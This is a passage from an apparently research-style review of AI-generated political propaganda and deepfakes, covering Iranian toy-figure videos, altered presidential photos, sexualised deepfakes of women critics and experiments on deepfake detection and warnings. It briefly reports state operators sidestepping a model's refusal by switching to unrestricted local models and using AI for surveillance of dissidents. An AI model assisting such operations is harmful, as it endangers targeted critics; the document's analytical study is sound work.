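This took the form of a death threat from a state at war with its target. But it is hard to read as intimidation, because the embassy in Dushanbe could not carry out divine punishment and had no power over Trump or his voters. The Obama video was much milder, but its publisher could have tried to do what it showed.

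The best-known videos came from Explosive Media, a Tehran outlet that uses Lego-style figures. In one, a plastic Trump falls through a whirlwind of documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. RRM Canada, a Canadian government unit that monitors foreign influence operations, reports in *Explosive Media* that in June 2025 the outlet was posting one-minute videos in Farsi with human presenters, and few people watched. On 7 March 2026 the outlet switched to English and AI toy figures. RRM Canada estimates that at least 83 million users watched in March, but it also gives 83 million as the total number of views, which can include many views by the same person.

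The mostly foreign audience fits persuasion or entertainment far better than a loyalty test. Less than 5% of the views came from accounts located in Iran or Russia, and most Iranians had no internet access because of a national shutdown. However, at a state-run rally in Tehran on 29 April, organisers showed Iranians an animation with an effigy of Trump and the coffins of American soldiers, and children played in front of it.

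Gateway Journalism Review's *War propaganda in the Age of AI* reports that the historian Nicholas Cull thinks the toy-brick videos are meant to embarrass the Trump administration and keep alive arguments such as the claim that the war was a distraction from the Epstein files. Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US intelligence community's centre on foreign influence, sees them as an attempt to damage America's reputation abroad and deepen Americans' reluctance to fight. But she warns in *Iran’s Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here’s How to Push Back* that reaching people does not necessarily mean persuading them.

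That warning applies to ISD's conclusion that the posts changed how people see Iran, from a repressive theocracy to a witty underdog. Sikora and Bodnar measured engagement and read the posts, but they didn't measure anyone's opinion of Iran before and after. People who already opposed the war may have just enjoyed seeing Trump ridiculed. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing the videos to randomly chosen viewers and then surveying them about Iran, the war and Trump.

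The videos may have intimidated people living in the Gulf. Some show Iranian missiles destroying specific power stations, airports and industrial sites there, most of which actually suffered only limited damage. Iran was firing real missiles, so a resident of a city shown in the videos might have taken them as a warning even while laughing at the cartoon figures. Finding out whether anyone did would require evidence from Gulf residents.

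Brandt considers this kind of trolling "not fundamentally deceptive" and argues that deepfake detection, labels and watermarks do not address it, since nobody can fact-check a joke. This is true of the embassies, which posted under their own names and did not hide their use of AI. Explosive Media is a harder case. Its representative first denied working for the government, then admitted in a BBC interview, republished by the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline, that the Iranian regime was a "customer". Viewers could see that the figures were synthetic but not who had paid for them, so a record of the sponsor would have given them information that a "made with AI" label would not.

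The cartoons also made ordinary false claims. One showed Iranian soldiers capturing an American airman, though US officials confirmed that special forces had rescued him. A TikTok influencer in the United States told her followers that the Lego videos were "shockingly accurate" and had revealed that the rescue was really a mission to seize uranium. This is a single example, but it shows that people can know a video is animated and still believe its story.

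Alongside Iran's openly artificial content, Iranian-backed outlets have published fabricated reports that they wanted people to believe, according to PolitiFact. The White House mixed film and video-game clips with footage of actual strikes on Iran in what critics called "hype videos". These videos are closer to the strongman photographs in the survey experiments than to the superhero cartoons, because they include real explosions.

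### What "slopaganda" explains

Commentators often call such material "slopaganda", a blend of "propaganda" and "AI slop". Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) coined the word in *Slopaganda* to mean propaganda made with generative AI. They argue that whoever shapes the information around a group can shape its decisions. Emma Briant, a propaganda researcher, told the BBC that the term is too weak for videos as sophisticated as Iran's.

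New Lines Magazine offers the fullest account of how an obvious fake might work on its audience. In this account, viewers know that Trump did not fly a jet over protesters, but they find an "emotional truth" in the realistic picture, which lets them register their existing belief that he could and would do it. By the same theory, the Jesus image failed because it left nothing to interpret.

The emotional truth explanation, which is close to the entertainment reading, explains the enthusiasm of people who already agree but little about anyone else's reaction. It also seems to fit every outcome, since a popular fake can be said to contain an emotional truth and an unpopular one to be too literal. A fairer test would be to predict which images supporters will reject.

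Other commentators see the memes as a distraction. Nora Benavidez of the advocacy group Free Press told AFP that Trump hopes arguments over his likeness to Christ will leave people with less energy to challenge the war or rising prices, according to Citizen Digital's *'Strategic distraction?' Trump ramps up AI memes ahead of midterms* (2026). If she is right, AI posts should become more frequent after bad news. A few posts that coincide with bad news would not show this, because Trump averaged about 20 posts a day in 2026 and there was nearly always some bad news, so researchers would need to compare the number of AI posts on bad days and ordinary ones.

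Few of these writers mention fear. New Lines Magazine comes closest when it says the Iranian videos convey dominance through ridicule, but it is describing the videos' style and gives no evidence that anyone felt dominated.

### Invented crowds for military rulers

Captain Ibrahim Traoré took power in Burkina Faso in a 2022 coup. Hundreds of fake clips show pop stars and Donald Trump endorsing him, or crowds of his supporters larger than those the pope draws, according to *Deepfakes are helping Africa’s strongmen stay in power* by the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank. The institute also names Rwanda's government and Sudan's paramilitary Rapid Support Forces as early users of AI propaganda.

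Unlike the American and Iranian cartoons, these clips work best if people believe them. A fake endorsement from a pop star does not help Traoré if everyone knows it is fake. The Institute for Security Studies therefore treats the clips as deception aimed at people with little experience of digital media, and recommends teaching digital literacy and training journalists to spot them.

Fake crowds could also discourage opponents. Surveys regularly find that most Africans prefer democracy to military rule. A Burkinabe who shares that view but keeps seeing huge crowds cheer for Traoré may conclude that almost everyone else disagrees, and that a protest would be small and dangerous. Havel's greengrocer and Wedeen's Syrians were isolated in a similar way, but their neighbours really were complying. Here the crowd does not exist, so detecting the fake would remove some of the pressure.

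The evidence does not show that the fake videos promoting Traoré keep people quiet. The Institute for Security Studies quotes journalists, a fact-checker and a researcher, but has no measurements of what viewers believed or did. It also notes that the largest number of posts promoting Traoré's myth often come from outside Burkina Faso. Foreign admirers or people who want clicks may have made some of them, in which case the government gained from a campaign it did not run. Traoré has also banned political parties and dissolved hundreds of civil society groups, which would keep many people quiet without any videos. Researchers could investigate this by asking Burkinabe viewers how many of their neighbours they think support him, before and after telling them that the crowds in the videos are fake.

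### Edited photographs that were meant to pass

Trump's account also posts fakes that are not cartoons. On 24 September 2026, the day after Xi Jinping landed at Joint Base Andrews for a state visit, it shared a picture of Trump saluting beside him on the tarmac. Footage showed both men's wives there too. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* reports that the wives are missing or hidden in the picture, and that the figure behind the two leaders appears to be Natalie Harp, a close aide to Trump.

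Accounts differ on exactly what changed. In *Trump Shares Doctored Photo That Appears to Replace Official With Natalie Harp* (2026), the news site gen-ai.news reports that experts consulted by the photography site PetaPixel concluded that Harp had replaced an official. *Trump delte manipuleret billede* (Madsen, 2026) describes how the Danish newspaper B.T. compared the picture with a genuine photograph from the news agency AFP and found several details that did not match. The White House did not comment.

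In October Trump posted a before-and-after comparison to show off restoration work on a White House column. Reddit users noticed that the steps on either side of the "restored" column were uneven, and Google's detection tool marked the picture as made or edited with OpenAI's software. gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026) summarises The Verge's report of this. Earlier in the year he had posted two pictures of the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool, supposedly from Obama's presidency and his own. The Daily Beast pointed out that the clouds and passers-by were identical and only the colour of the water differed.

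Each of these fakes makes a small, flattering claim about the real world that fails if viewers notice the edit. Intimidation does not explain any of them. A deception-centred threat model fits them well, except that such models usually describe fakes made by a foreign agent or an anonymous account. Detection was also useful in these cases, but it was easy because other photographers had recorded the same scene or the editing was careless. A more careful edit of an event that nobody else photographed might never have been discovered.

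Mixing the two kinds of fake on one account could help the publisher, because when someone exposes an edited photograph, officials can call it a meme, as they did with the picture of Levy Armstrong. The public does not seem to accept this excuse. In a poll taken less than two weeks after that picture appeared, 74% of US adults said it was unacceptable for a president to post AI-altered content about real events, and 10% said it was acceptable, according to YouGov's *Acceptability of Presidential Actions* (2026). Of the 40 presidential actions in the survey, only refusing to obey the Supreme Court was acceptable to fewer people (9%).

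## Evidence from people targeted with synthetic images

Few people targeted with fake images have Nekima Levy Armstrong's experience or public profile. Researchers have asked women in public life about the online abuse they receive and how they react to it, and several exiled activists have described fake images of themselves. Many of these women say less in public because of online abuse, which now includes AI images, but it is much less clear how much the AI images contribute to this effect.

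### Surveys of women in public life

UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, commissioned a survey with UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists that ran from 27 August to 13 November 2025. *Tipping Point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 641 women from 119 countries, mainly journalists, activists and writers. Respondents ticked everything on a list that they had "personally been subjected to" online. Six per cent ticked "deepfakes or manipulated images/video", which also covers photo editing without AI. Twelve per cent said someone had shared personal images of them without their consent.

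Another question asked how they had reacted to the online violence they experienced.

| Group | Targeted with deepfakes or manipulated images | Self-censor on social media | Self-censor at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists and media workers | 5% | 45% | 22% |
| Human rights defenders and activists | 8% | 43% | 20% |
| Writers and other public communicators | 10% | 50% | 26% |
| All women surveyed | 6% | 41% | 19% |

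The self-censorship figures cover reactions to every kind of online violence, including written threats, hate speech and the publication of home addresses, so they don't show that deepfakes silenced 41% of these women. The journalists reported the fewest fake images, yet they self-censored on social media slightly more often than the activists.

Posetti and colleagues don't report whether women who had faced deepfakes censored themselves more than the others. The comparison would be weak anyway, because only about 38 of the 641 women (6%) had faced deepfakes. Researchers could reliably detect only a gap of about 23 percentage points or more.

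The survey's best-known AI figure is the 24% of women who had experienced AI-assisted abuse. Posetti and colleagues describe this as one in four of all the women who responded, but according to City St George's, the London university whose academics oversaw the survey, it is a share of the 70% who had experienced online violence in their work. That makes about 17% of all respondents. The figure covers any abuse that AI tools generated or amplified, not only images.

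The share of women journalists who said they held back on social media because of online violence rose from 30% in a 2020 survey to 45% in a similar survey in 2025. Image generators spread between the two surveys, but only 4.5% of the journalists in 2025 reported deepfakes or manipulated images. Even if all of them would otherwise have spoken freely, that would explain less than a third of the increase. Some of the rest may come from women who have seen a colleague targeted this way and fear the same, which a question about personal experience would miss.

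The researchers recruited people through professional and campaigning networks and invited them to pass the survey on, and they state that the results are not generalisable. The percentages may be too high because women who have suffered abuse may be more likely to answer a survey about it, or too low because women who have already left journalism or activism are harder to reach through those networks. Although 210 men also completed the survey, the published results cover only women, so they cannot show whether men who receive similar abuse fall silent as often.

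Posetti and colleagues give no figure for women who left public life altogether. They quote a journalist and community organiser who resigned in December 2023 because of relentless pressure and was living on rice porridge, but she does not mention AI in the quoted passage. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, makes the stronger claim that "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake sexual images, have driven many targets out of public life or their careers. A count of those people would be valuable.

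### Fake images of sitting politicians

Website audits avoid the bias that comes from who chooses to answer a survey. For *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched for sexual deepfakes of all 5,872 sitting members of the EU's national parliaments. The search linked 138 women (about one in 14) and nine men (about one in 500) to such material. After adjusting for age, prominence, political leaning and other differences, Shultz estimated that women were 33 times as likely as men to be affected. The study is one of the few with a proper comparison group.

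In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and reported that the problem affects one in six of the women. That figure covers much more than fake images. They found manipulated images still online of eight members, all women, or about one in 35 of the women. Most of the other cases were pages that placed a politician's portrait beside a link to a nudify app, or search results for pages that no longer existed.

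Neither audit measures whether the images silenced anyone. Some of these politicians may not know that the pages exist. All of them were still in office when the researchers searched, so the data would not include a woman who had resigned over such images or decided not to stand. To measure these effects, researchers would have to interview former members and people who considered running, and compare women who had faced the images with similar women who had not.

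### Critics of China living abroad

Carmen Lau, a former district councillor in Hong Kong, fled to Britain after China's national security law led to the arrest of hundreds of activists and opposition figures. In late 2025 her former neighbours in Maidenhead, near London, received letters containing fake sexualised images of her and a false claim that she was selling sexual services. The letters came from Macau, according to a Guardian report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

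Lau told The Fuller Project's *Digital tech is being used to intimidate women activists beyond national borders* that she felt uneasy about going out and meeting those neighbours. The images looked authentic, she said, and "I didn't know who believed the letters were real." She has been taking a break from work and public life since December 2025. Her account is close to the testimony of withdrawal that critics of deception-centred threat models need, but she has not been completely silent. In 2026 she described the letters to an audience at the Oslo Freedom Forum, according to the Human Rights Foundation.

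Lau told the BBC, in a story republished by MyJoyOnline, that the images were "AI-generated or photo-shopped", so AI may not have been used. The sender is also unknown. A postmark shows where a letter was posted but not who ordered it, and Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that police in Britain and Australia could not trace the origin of the images of Lau or of similar ones of Ted Hui, another exiled Hong Kong activist.

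Human Rights Watch describes a 2024 campaign of threatening posts against the family of Deng Yuwen, a US-based critic of China's government, which investigators traced to China's security agencies. It also argues that Beijing's arrest warrants and bounties mark exiles as enemies of the state and so encourage harassment that Beijing may not direct. If so, investigators might find no official who ordered the abuse, even though government policy had caused it.

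The attribution is firmer in Canada. RRM Canada's *Canada targeted in a new Chinese transnational repression campaign linked to ‘Spamouflage’* describes a campaign against ten Mandarin-speaking critics that began in August 2024. Dozens of bot-like accounts posted sexual deepfakes of one of them, and a website published that person's home phone number, birth date and passport number. RRM Canada has "high confidence" that China's government was responsible. Its analysts found accounts that had taken part in earlier campaigns against the Dalai Lama and US candidates, and they saw the same copying of text and stray Chinese characters. These features are typical of Spamouflage, a network that Meta tied in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

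The Canadian fakes had obvious audio and visual distortions, and hardly anyone saw them. The network produced more than 5,000 posts, and nearly all of those on X had at most one like, share or comment and no more than 30 views. The campaign failed as public disinformation, but the target still saw the images, and the same accounts and website could show that someone knew the target's phone and passport numbers.

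In May 2026 Laura Harth, a campaigner in Italy, disclosed that she was a target of AI-made sexualised images. She works for Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group that exposed China's covert police stations abroad. According to The Bureau's *She Exposed Beijing's Secret Police. Now Its AI Porn Deepfakes Smear Her*, her organisation attributes the images to Spamouflage. The Bureau says Western institutions do not dispute this, but the official findings it cites concern the network's earlier activity. Impiombato and Chang (2026), in *China’s transnational interference threatens digital rights globally*, also treat the campaign as Beijing's. The attribution is plausible, though less well documented than the Canadian one. Harth wrote that she refused to give the people responsible "the satisfaction of my silence".

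### What the operators told their superiors

Some evidence comes from a person who appears to have worked on such campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT account that the company linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to one of those status reports, the operations had 300 staff in a single province.

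The reports describe attempts to frighten critics and to discredit them. Operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident that public statements had broken the law. They tied three dissidents to a sex scandal. They also spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the activist Jie Lijian, who was alive. OpenAI found an account that had posted an obituary of Jie in August 2023, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on the false claim of his death that year. OpenAI could not confirm many of the other claims.

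Some reports claimed that dissidents had lost followers, become less active or given up entirely. If true, this would be direct evidence of silencing, but officials have a reason to exaggerate their success to superiors. OpenAI found that three of the named targets still had active accounts on 30 November 2025. The user also reported modest engagement, with fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms drawing over 300 shares or comments.

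The reports contain more evidence about harassment than about AI. OpenAI found no sign that its models had made the content it traced online. The user said that teams ran Chinese models on their own computers for monitoring, translation and writing, among other tasks. In a later case, described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), a China-linked group asked the company's models for insults aimed at the exiled dissident Li Ying, and the models refused to write personal attacks. Such a refusal does little against an operator who can switch to a model without that restriction.

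AI may help governments more by finding critics than by making fake images of them. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarises a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described state-linked organisations, contractors and spyware vendors that used its Claude models to build and run surveillance, some of it targeting dissidents abroad. A threat model limited to synthetic media would leave out this surveillance, even though a message is more frightening when its sender knows where the recipient lives.

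### Frightening a critic and discrediting one

Sexualised attacks on women in politics aim both to undermine their credibility and to deter them from taking part, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Women in an artificially enhanced information space* (2026). Deterrence depends only on how the target reacts, while loss of credibility depends on other people thinking less of her, usually because they believe the image or the story attached to it.

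After Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan, a TikTok account and a Facebook page posted a video making a false sexual allegation about her. Hundreds of apparently AI-written comments then simulated public interest, according to underreportedchina's *For Beijing’s Foreign Disinformation, The Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived*. The smear would have failed if viewers had recognised that the allegation was false and the comments were fake.

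Lau's case involves both mechanisms. She knew that the images were fake, but part of her distress came from not knowing whether her neighbours did. A credible notice to every recipient that the images were fake might have eased that worry, but someone would still have sent sexualised pictures of her to people she might meet in the street.

In *Deepfake Abuse*, Ivanov recounts how Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, published fake sexualised images of herself and called deepfakes a dangerous tool. This dealt with doubt about whether the images were real, because anyone who had seen them was then likely to hear that they were fake. Meloni added that many other people could not respond as she had. A prime minister can reach the whole country, but a local councillor who did the same might only show the images to more people.

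Political scientists have measured the effect of discrediting critics with criminal charges instead of images. Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who challenged Xi Jinping's demand for media loyalty in 2016, was sentenced to 18 years for corruption in 2020. Some observers thought his real offence was criticising the Communist Party. In *Disguised Repression*, Pan, Xu and Xu use the title phrase to mean charging political opponents with non-political crimes. They argue that such charges destroy a critic's moral standing, so fewer people object to the punishment.

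In a 2022 experiment, 1,065 people, mostly from Chinese cities, read about an unnamed public figure who had criticised the government. One group read nothing about a punishment. The others read that the critic had been sentenced to three years in prison, either for the political crime of "spreading harmful information", for soliciting prostitutes or for tax evasion. Compared with the political charge, the two non-political charges lowered support for the critic, made the arrest seem more reasonable and made people less willing to express solidarity online.

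Pan and colleagues studied 13.7 million Weibo posts that mentioned any of 28 critics whom the authorities arrested around the time of a 2013 crackdown. They trained a language model to classify each post as supporting or opposing the critic.

| Charge | Supportive posts before arrest | After | Hostile posts before arrest | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political (17 critics) | 42% | 58% | 21% | 19% |
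| Non-political (11 critics) | 40% | 28% | 16% | 51% |

The Weibo figures show only a correlation, because the government chose whom to charge with what and tended to use non-political charges against critics with more followers. Together with the experiment, though, they show how discrediting a critic differs from a display of force. An openly political arrest rallied some people to the critic's side, while a charge of sexual or financial misconduct turned people against the critic.

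The researchers take this as evidence against the idea that the charges work by signalling strength, since a signal of strength alone should not make people approve of the arrest. Their account explains why the charges had different effects, but fear could still have deterred people in all three groups. The survey asked about solidarity only after telling people of an arrest, so it cannot show how many the arrest itself deterred.

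Fear does appear in one of the study's weaker results. At the end of the survey, participants could answer sensitive questions about criticism of the government. Self-described critics with laxer moral views defended the government more often if they had read about the prostitution charge than if they had read of no punishment. Pan and colleagues suggest these people were more likely to have something the state could use against them. The subgroup had 307 people, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. If their explanation is right, a fabricated image could threaten more people, because it can be used against someone who has done nothing wrong.

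Fake images may be less effective than real charges at discrediting people, however. Most participants thought the critic was guilty, with 89% rating the likelihood at 5 or more out of 10, though that includes the midpoint. Pan and colleagues argue that governments have good reason to use genuine offences, because a camera or a witness can expose an invented one and damage the state's credibility. An anonymous deepfake lacks a court's backing, and its target can deny it. Pan and colleagues also expect false or selective charges to work less well in polarised countries, where a politician's supporters are likely to doubt them.

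### Laws that do not depend on deception

Laws on intimate images usually depend on whether the person shown consented, as does the EU's new ban on AI systems that make such images. These laws therefore fit this harm better than a duty to label deep fakes.

The United States and Britain now require platforms to remove AI-made intimate images within 48 hours, according to Shultz and colleagues. The American rule comes from the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. France and Australia passed laws on deepfakes in 2024, and Italy made spreading them a crime in October 2025, though Italian authorities act only if the victim complains. EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal. Its strictest duties apply to the largest platforms, but most of this material is on small, often offshore sites.

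These laws generally apply after someone has made an image and the victim has found it. Even more than a month after the authorities seized one prolific deepfake site, Shultz could still find 47 of its records through Google. Politicians in countries with deepfake laws were no less exposed than politicians elsewhere, which Shultz attributes to poor enforcement. Countries with a worse problem may also have passed laws sooner, so a comparison at a single moment cannot show whether the laws helped.

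Shultz and colleagues therefore want regulators to act earlier and without waiting for a complaint. They propose that search engines drop all results from seized sites, and that app stores, payment companies and web hosts take responsibility for the services they support. The EU's ban already applies at the source, and they want it to cover both pages that direct people to nudify apps and the misuse of models that anyone can download.

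Victims who go to the police often get little help. In the UN Women survey, a quarter of the women had reported online violence, and only 10% of those said prosecutors had brought charges. About a quarter of those who reported it said police made them feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media, avoiding controversial subjects or taking less visible roles at work. Some of the withdrawal that researchers attribute to abusers may therefore result from police advice.

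Intimate-image laws also don't cover much of the coercive use described here. They would not apply to the fake pictures of Caitlin Roper's death, which were violent, or to Jie's false obituary, which showed a gravestone, because neither was sexual. Those cases fall under laws on threats and harassment, which require the police to identify a sender. Lau's images were sexual, but they arrived on paper, so a 48-hour deadline for websites to remove such images could not help her.

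## Tests of whether synthetic media deceives and whether defences help

Experiments suggest that people recognise good synthetic media only slightly better than chance, so Carmen Lau was right to worry that her neighbours might believe the fake images of her. This is the best evidence for threat models centred on deception. But a fake can also harm the person it shows when viewers know it is fake, and warnings remove only part of that harm.

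### How well people recognise synthetic media

For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 US adults 18 short, silent videos each in November 2025. Half were real and half were made with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. All showed ordinary scenes related to health, the environment or entertainment. Participants classified 62.5% of the videos correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. On average, they had judged their own accuracy well, expecting to get about 62% right, but they also expected to beat most other people. Those who were overconfident in their individual judgements were more inclined to call a video real and more willing to share it with family or friends.

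Some techniques for making synthetic video deceive viewers more often than others. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to judge 36 silent clips, half of them real. Overall accuracy was 60%, but it ranged from 79% for clips that animated a still picture to 43% for clips that Veo 3 generated from a written description. Viewers took 57% of the Veo 3 clips for real, compared with 64% of the genuine clips. The study used only six clips for each technique, so a different selection might have given quite different figures. Cloned voices may be even harder to detect. Sarfraz and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid in which listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

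The participants had no caption, account name or news coverage to help them. People online usually have some of that information, though they are also less likely to be looking for fakes. Videos from newer generators are probably harder to spot than those made with 2025 generators.

Whether a fake video deceives people also depends on what it claims. In 2020 the political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger asked people to pick out the deepfakes in a feed of eight news clips. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, 89% recognised a fake in which Donald Trump announced his resignation, but only 21% recognised one in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial point about an opponent's tax plan. Lucas concludes that a fake becomes less credible as it becomes more scandalous.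 If so, the fakes that deceive most easily tend to be the least useful to an attacker, who needs a claim that is both damaging and plausible.

### Whether fake video changes minds more than other falsehoods

The same researchers put an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, then a Democratic presidential candidate, into a simulated Facebook feed. It fooled 42% of people who saw it as a deepfake video, 44% who heard it as audio and 42% who read it as text. The project had a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people. The deepfake made viewers like Warren less, but not significantly more so than a traditional attack ad did.

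This result supports worrying about deception, because a story that fools more than 40% of people is dangerous in any format. It gives less support to worrying about deepfakes in particular. If a written lie works as well as a forged video, detecting forged videos still leaves other equally effective ways to deceive people.

The Warren video used 2020 technology, and a later experiment suggests that quality makes some difference. The psychologist Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked an undergraduate with no special training to make deepfakes of plausible but damaging stories about two Irish politicians, and tested them on 443 people in Ireland. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of participants who read a fake story as text said they remembered the event, compared with 14% for audio or video deepfakes and 25% for a higher-quality deepfake from a paid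 service.

The deepfakes changed voting intentions less consistently than they created false memories. The paid-for deepfake of Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, reduced participants' willingness to vote for him by 23%, and an audio-only version reduced it by 31%. The fakes of Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader, had no effect on voting intentions.

*Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) found that a video can do harm even when people doubt it. In spring 2023, the researchers showed 802 Austrians one of four posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The control group saw a genuine clip of her talking about Christian values. The other three groups saw the false claim that she mainly welcomed Christian refugees, presented through a misleading caption on the genuine clip, a crude edit or a deepfake.

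Viewers found the deepfake the least credible of the four, about one point below the genuine clip on a seven-point scale. But people who saw it agreed more with the false claim than the control group (4.0 against 3.5) and rated von der Leyen's integrity lower (3.5 against 4.1). The crude edit raised agreement with the false claim at least as much (4.3), but did not clearly damage her reputation. Three other false beliefs, about the EU and its treatment of refugees, did not change.

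Experts still worry most about video. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 experts rated the threat from video deepfakes at 6.2 out of 7, above audio (5.9), images (5.7) and text (5.6). For health, they rated text highest. The gaps are small, and experts' expectations are weaker evidence than audiences' actual reactions.

### When viewers know that the content is fake

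*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a deepfake still influences people who have been warned that it is fake. Two of its three experiments used a one-minute video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, seems to admit on a hidden camera that he took a bribe. The third used a video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Before watching, some participants read a warning that the video was a deepfake, some read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read no warning. A comparison group saw the Carter video with slot machine noise drowning out the confession.

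The table gives the share of participants who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Experiment | No warning | General warning | Specific warning | Confession inaudible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, 2022 (175 people, US) | – | – | 53% | 12% |
| Bribe, 2023 (275 people, US) | 86% | 63% | 47% | 10% |
| Eating meat, 2024 (223 people, UK) | 88% | – | 56% | – |

Participants in the 2023 experiment also rated Carter's guilt from −3 to 3. The average was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with the specific warning and −0.29 when the confession was inaudible, so the specific warning removed about three-fifths of the video's effect. Among participants who accepted that they had watched a deepfake, between 45% and 54% still judged the person guilty because of it, so the possibility that some people ignored the warning does not explain the remaining effect.

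Critics of deception-centred threat models can cite these numbers as evidence that a fake still does harm after a warning. Defenders can reply that the fake did much more harm without a warning, and that most of the harm therefore came from deception.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the set-up may explain part of the result. Carter was fictional, and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. They may have treated the confession as part of a story, just as cinema audiences think a character is guilty while knowing the film is made up.

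*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) gave participants more context. In the first experiment, 1,250 people in Britain read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run crash, in which a local politician's only role was to comment on the road's safety. Most of them then watched a deepfake in which a witness accused the politician of being the driver. A specific warning clearly lowered participants' belief in his guilt and accounted for about 13% of the variation in their scores. But people who read the warning still thought him guiltier than people who saw no video did. That might be reasonable, because the warning said only that the content was "likely to be false".

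Experiments with deepfakes of real politicians avoid the problem of using fictional characters. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021. American participants saw a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who stormed the Capitol, and Dutch participants saw one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine videos but still thought less of the politicians afterwards.

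A fact-check straight after the video made people believe it even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Media literacy tips before the video had almost no effect. Most of the damage to the politicians' reputations had faded by the end of the week, but a second viewing made it worse among the Americans, so repeated exposure might prolong it in a real campaign.

Some commentators say that known fakes influence people because they feel true. AInauten's *‘They feel true’*, a short summary on an AI news site, applies the idea to invented women in military uniform whose images idealise Trump and earn money for the people who make them. It reports researchers' views but gives no sample or effect size. The Hameleers experiment fits the idea poorly. If a known fake works by confirming what people already feel, Pelosi's critics should have reacted most strongly, but the damage to her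 ratings was greatest among people who had supported her. This may be because her critics already rated her so low that their ratings had little room to fall.

Labels have even less effect when the content is a written argument. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, the messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named AI or a human expert as the writer. Most participants believed the labels, but this did not change their response to the messages.

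That response can be rational, since a good argument is no worse for coming from a machine. The wording of a disclosure therefore matters. People have a reason to change their minds if a label reads "this never happened", but not if it reads "AI made this", which only identifies the message's origin. The EU's duty to disclose deep fakes is closer to the second kind of label.

The 10-point effect is not a forecast of an election. The field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests that persuasion effective in a single survey may achieve much less over weeks of ordinary life, even when people do not know that AI is behind it.

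### Genuine footage dismissed as fake

Telling people to watch out for deepfakes also makes them doubt real videos. In the 2023 Carter experiment, some participants saw genuine footage of an actor making the same confession. The general warning lowered their average rating of his guilt from 2.18 to 1.49, although it did not make them significantly more likely to call the video a deepfake. In Murphy's Irish experiment, a third of participants identified a true story as false.

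The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit guilty people can get from such doubt. For example, a politician caught misbehaving on camera can claim that the video is a deepfake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this with real scandals. They report in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes* that they surveyed more than 15,000 Americans in five studies between 2020 and 2022. When people had only read about a scandal, politicians who called it misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The tactic was less successful against video, according to Williamson's summary in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*.

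Video may offer less protection against false denials now that deepfakes are familiar. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an experiment from early 2024 in which 182 people in Germany each watched a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech and were told that the politician was allegedly drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, a large difference, and were more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video.

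But only about a sixth of that gain came through participants' doubts about the video. The apology may have lowered the ratings because it admitted drunkenness at work. Every group read a statement, so it is unclear whether the lie helped the politicians or the apology hurt them. The sample was also young and mostly students.

In a two-wave experiment with 788 people, Marquart found that falsely calling an authentic video misinformation or disinformation lowered its credibility for three days. The accusations did not change participants' policy preferences, and participants found the accusation of disinformation less credible than the milder accusation of misinformation.

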